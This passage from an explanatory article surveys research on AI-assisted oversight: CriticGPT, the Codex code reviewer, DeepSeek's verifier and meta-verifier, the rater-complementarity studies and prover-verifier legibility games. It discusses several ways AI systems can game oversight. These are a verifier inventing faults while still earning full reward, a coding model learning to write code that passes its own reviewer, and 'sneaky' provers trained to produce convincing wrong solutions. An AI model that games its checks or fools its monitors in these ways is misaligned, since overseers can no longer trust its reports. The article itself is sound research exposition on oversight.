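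The second failure is more serious for AI-assisted oversight. Most of the experiments measured the quality of critiques and assumed that better critiques would lead people to better judgements. The team tested that assumption directly on hard programming competition problems, whose solutions can be checked with automatic tests. They gave contractors two solutions to a problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and asked which was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run the code. Some also saw a critique of each solution.

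Contractors who had the critiques did slightly better on average, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The paper describes the results as "broadly negative", and Leike called the verdict "a resounding 'maybe'" in his talk.

McAleese and colleagues suspected that the critic had too little computing power for the task. ChatGPT could rarely solve problems hard enough to challenge the contractors, so the team had to generate a great many attempts to get a correct one. The critic, an early version without the search, criticised each solution only once and could not find the bugs. The team did not test whether many more attempts by the critic would have changed the result. Contractors' accuracy fell sharply as the problems became harder, so there was plenty of room for a critic to help, and the team expected the same experiment to be more informative with stronger critics.

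## Mid-2024 to 2026: the objections to AI critics and the later evidence

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, McAleese explained its purpose to the magazine IEEE Spectrum. He said that judging a model's answers gets harder as the model improves, and that better judgements would train better models. But he called critique "not a strong enough approach" for bias and for topics on which people disagree.

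Stephen Casper, first author of a 2023 survey of the limits of RLHF, praised the work but worried that people might end up approving whatever the AI suggested and that the AI's subtle biases would enter the feedback. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an MIT professor who co-wrote the survey, told Wired that CriticGPT might be a step toward more effective feedback in the long run, according to MIT News.

### From short programs to whole repositories

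CriticGPT was tested mostly on short pieces of code. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that it could not open other files or explore a project, as later coding agents would need to. It also commented on one passage at a time, but OpenAI noted that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer.

Maja Trębacz, who devised CriticGPT's search procedure, later worked on a reviewer without these restrictions. It is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and checks pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Most earlier tools were given only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to all the project's files and let it run code. GPT-5 then caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for code review improved it further.

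They also had an answer to a question that the CriticGPT team had left open, which was how many false alarms to accept in return for finding more bugs. A comment is worth making if this sum is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a bug would take five hours to deal with later, checking the comment takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes another hour. A comment with an 80% chance of being right saves 3.3 hours on average. One with a 20% chance loses about 20 minutes, even though the possible bug is just as serious. The team therefore chose to miss some bugs so that programmers would keep reading the comments.

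By October 2025 the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every one inside the company. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This is better evidence than a contractor's opinion in one respect, because the author knows the project. But it is only a rough measure of accuracy, since authors can ignore a real problem or make an unnecessary change.

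It also doesn't account for the problems the reviewer missed. *The Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a set of tests that don't depend on matching a human reviewer's wording. Codex passed 20.1% of them with its standard settings, and four review agents together passed 41.5%. Yet 84% of the agents' comments were useful. According to the article, the scores were low because the agents looked at different things from the human reviewers. A useful set of comments can therefore still leave out much of what a person would have raised.

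Another concern is that the same underlying model writes and reviews the code in Codex, so it may miss its own kinds of mistake or learn to write code that gets past the review. Trębacz and colleagues watched for this by comparing how often programmers acted on the reviewer's comments. They did so for 46% of comments on code written entirely by Codex and 53% of those on human-written code. The team considered the reviewer similarly effective on both. However, when they limited how much computing it could use, its ability to find known bugs fell faster for Codex's code than for people's. This gives some reason for caution, although the test covered only bugs that people had already confirmed.

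McAleese and colleagues also warned in 2024 that strong bug detection could help attackers who had access to a program's source code. They did not believe CriticGPT was good enough to change cybersecurity, and that judgement still looks right for a research system that reviewed short Python programs. The general warning became more important in 2026, when far more capable models brought a surge in AI-found software flaws. Anthropic was worried enough about one of these models, Claude Mythos, to limit it at first to selected partners under Project Glasswing. Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary.

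### Checking the critic's complaints

CriticGPT still often reported bugs that did not exist, and OpenAI found that contractors sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading these reports. One remedy is to train another model to check whether the problems a critic reports are real. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, applied this method to mathematical proofs.

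Their critic, which they call a verifier, lists the faults in a proof and gives it a score. A complete proof gets 1, one with minor errors gets 0.5, and one with a fatal error gets 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer it came to their scores:

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

Under this formula, if a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips a step, a verifier can report a nonexistent algebra mistake, give the proof 0.5 and still receive the full reward. So experts also graded the verifier's lists of faults, and the team used these grades to train a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a verifier that invents a fault no longer receives the full reward, even when its score is right.

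The average grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs remained just as accurate. But the meta-verifier gave those grades, so some of the improvement could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts, including analyses it accepts by mistake.

McAleese and colleagues had not known whether critique could serve as the first layer of recursive reward modelling, with further models helping to judge the critics. DeepSeek's results suggest that it can, at least for proofs. Shao and colleagues found that checking a reported fault was easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, they replaced human labels with automatic ones. The verifier analysed each new proof several times, and a reported fault counted only if most of the meta-verifier's checks confirmed it. The automatic labels that the team checked agreed well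 with expert judgement.

All this takes a lot of computing. For the hardest problems, the system ran 4,096 analyses before it revised anything, 64 for each of 64 proofs. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) criticises such methods for using so much computing and proposes rejecting a proof as soon as any one of several checks finds an error. This makes false alarms more damaging. If each check had a 5% chance of wrongly finding an error in a sound proof, 20 independent checks would reject it 64% of the time. Confirming each error before counting it reduces that risk but takes more computing.

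### Better judgement or more trust?

Casper's first worry was that even an accurate critic could make the person redundant in practice. Google DeepMind raised the same problem in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), warning that raters might always defer to an assistant that gave a persuasive explanation.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested how different kinds of help affect raters. Online raters and an AI fact-checker researched whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. The AI matched labels from more careful raters 87.7% of the time, and individual online raters matched them 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority view of several online raters raised the human figure to 80.6%.

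The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority view. When people decided those sentences and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy was 89.3%. People could therefore still improve the results of an AI that was more accurate than they were on average.

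The next experiment tested different ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of the AI's work or none of it. Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw search results and selected quotations reached 73.3%, the only significant improvement.

Showing raters quotations without the AI's verdict raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, and did not measurably lower it when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, raters did significantly worse than people without help. Showing raters two opposing AI arguments, as in a short debate, neither helped nor harmed them.

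This result is unfavourable to AI critics, because a critique consists largely of reasoning and a verdict. It is more favourable to the quotations that GopherCite and Sparrow gave their raters. Vladimir Mikulik, who had proposed GopherCite's approach with McAleese, was also an author of this study. The result may not apply equally to code, since a programmer can often test a complaint by running the program. The study's raters also had help only on sentences where the AI was unsure, where trusting its verdict is most dangerous.

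When raters were shown quotations, the combined system reached 91.3%. Part of this gain may come from practice, because raters could take part in more than one round. By a later round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Quotations no longer helped these more practised raters, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A company would therefore have to keep testing whether its assistant helped, because results from new raters may not hold once they gain experience.

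Experts can struggle to judge AI help too. In a November 2025 talk, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to assess comments on code they did not maintain. She had sometimes thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour's work that Codex was right. That weakens the assumption that a reported bug is quick to confirm. She had also begun to see people treat a clean review as proof that code was safe. Her team reported that fewer accepted changes now needed bug fixes afterwards, which suggests that Codex's reviews prevent mistakes even though some people trust them too much.

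### Does better feedback train a better model?

Like the 2022 experiment with summaries, the CriticGPT project did not train a new model on the assisted ratings. McAleese and colleagues said that doing so was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but acknowledged that critics might remove some human biases while introducing consistent new ones.

That was Casper's second worry, and it matters for the same reason as a blind spot that contractors share. Suppose a critic always reports a missing check for an empty list but never reports that a program is slow. Contractors who rely on it will mark programs down for the first fault and overlook the second. Each rating may be more accurate than it would be without the critic, yet the model still learns to ignore speed.

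DeepSeek's work comes closest to testing the assumption. Shao and colleagues used their verifier's scores as the reward for a model that writes proofs, and mathematicians then graded its best work. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These results show that a critic's judgement can help produce a strong model. But the verifier had replaced the human raters, so the experiment does not show whether people provide better training data with a critic's help than without it.

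Trębacz and colleagues warned that training a model too hard to satisfy an AI critic might also make its code overcautious or stylised. They use one set of checks for training and another for programmers. The training checks can be oversensitive, because no person has to read every false alarm, and they can use extra information about the task.

### Making answers easier to check

McAleese also contributed to a different approach, which trains the answering model to make its work easier to check. He was one of six co-authors on *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, July 2024). The team first trained a model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution,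 became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

The team's alternative is a game between a large "prover" and a much smaller "verifier", played in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. The "helpful" role rewards correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the "sneaky" role rewards incorrect ones that do.
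3. The new solutions join the training data for a fresh verifier, and the next round begins.

The prover writes several solutions to each problem. If s is the verifier's score for one of them minus the average for the group, the prover's reward is:

- s, if s is positive and the solution fits the role
- −s, if s is positive and the solution does not fit the role
- −1, if s is zero or negative

A sneaky prover is rewarded most for a wrong solution that looks much better than its other attempts, and penalized for a convincing correct one. The verifier should accept the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and reject every incorrect solution from a sneaky prover of the same kind (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues proved that an ideal equilibrium of the game has both properties, but the proof does not guarantee them for real models.

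Over successive rounds, sneaky provers needed more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors became faster and better at judging its solutions. By the end, the contractors found its solutions about as easy to judge as the original model's, though it solved many more problems. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the "legibility tax".

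The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. These results come from school mathematics problems with known answers, which are very different from the problems where people most need help. The sneaky prover could also replace contractors in writing subtly wrong answers for training critics.

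*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) aims to avoid the legibility tax by using one model to solve the problem and training a second to rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check. This made solutions look clearer without reducing accuracy, though the researchers left careful tests with human readers for later. The rewrite has to be faithful, or a neat new argument could hide a mistake in the original.

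### Rewards that do not need a rater

McAleese then turned in his public statements to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a December 2024 thread on X about OpenAI's o3, he attributed its progress over the earlier o1 to more reinforcement learning. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* lists o3's announced results, including 25% on FrontierMath, a set of problems that each take expert mathematicians hours to solve.

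The FrontierMath score caused a dispute the following month. Epoch AI, the research institute that created the test, acknowledged that OpenAI had funded it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. McAleese, who was still at OpenAI in January 2025, said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3, but outsiders could not verify this.

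Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because a computer can often check the result. In the earlier example of a function that averages a list, an automatic test with an empty list would catch the crash every time, even if no contractor noticed it. Someone still has to think of that test and decide what the function should return. Code can also pass all its tests and still be insecure or very hard to maintain.

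A correct final answer can also come from bad reasoning. Shao and colleagues found that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and approved proofs with obvious errors. In Kirchner's experiment, rewarding correctness alone made the solutions harder for people to check. When the question is what people want, there may be no answer to test against. Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary for such questions, because an AI system is unlikely to work out human preferences in a completely new situation without asking anyone.
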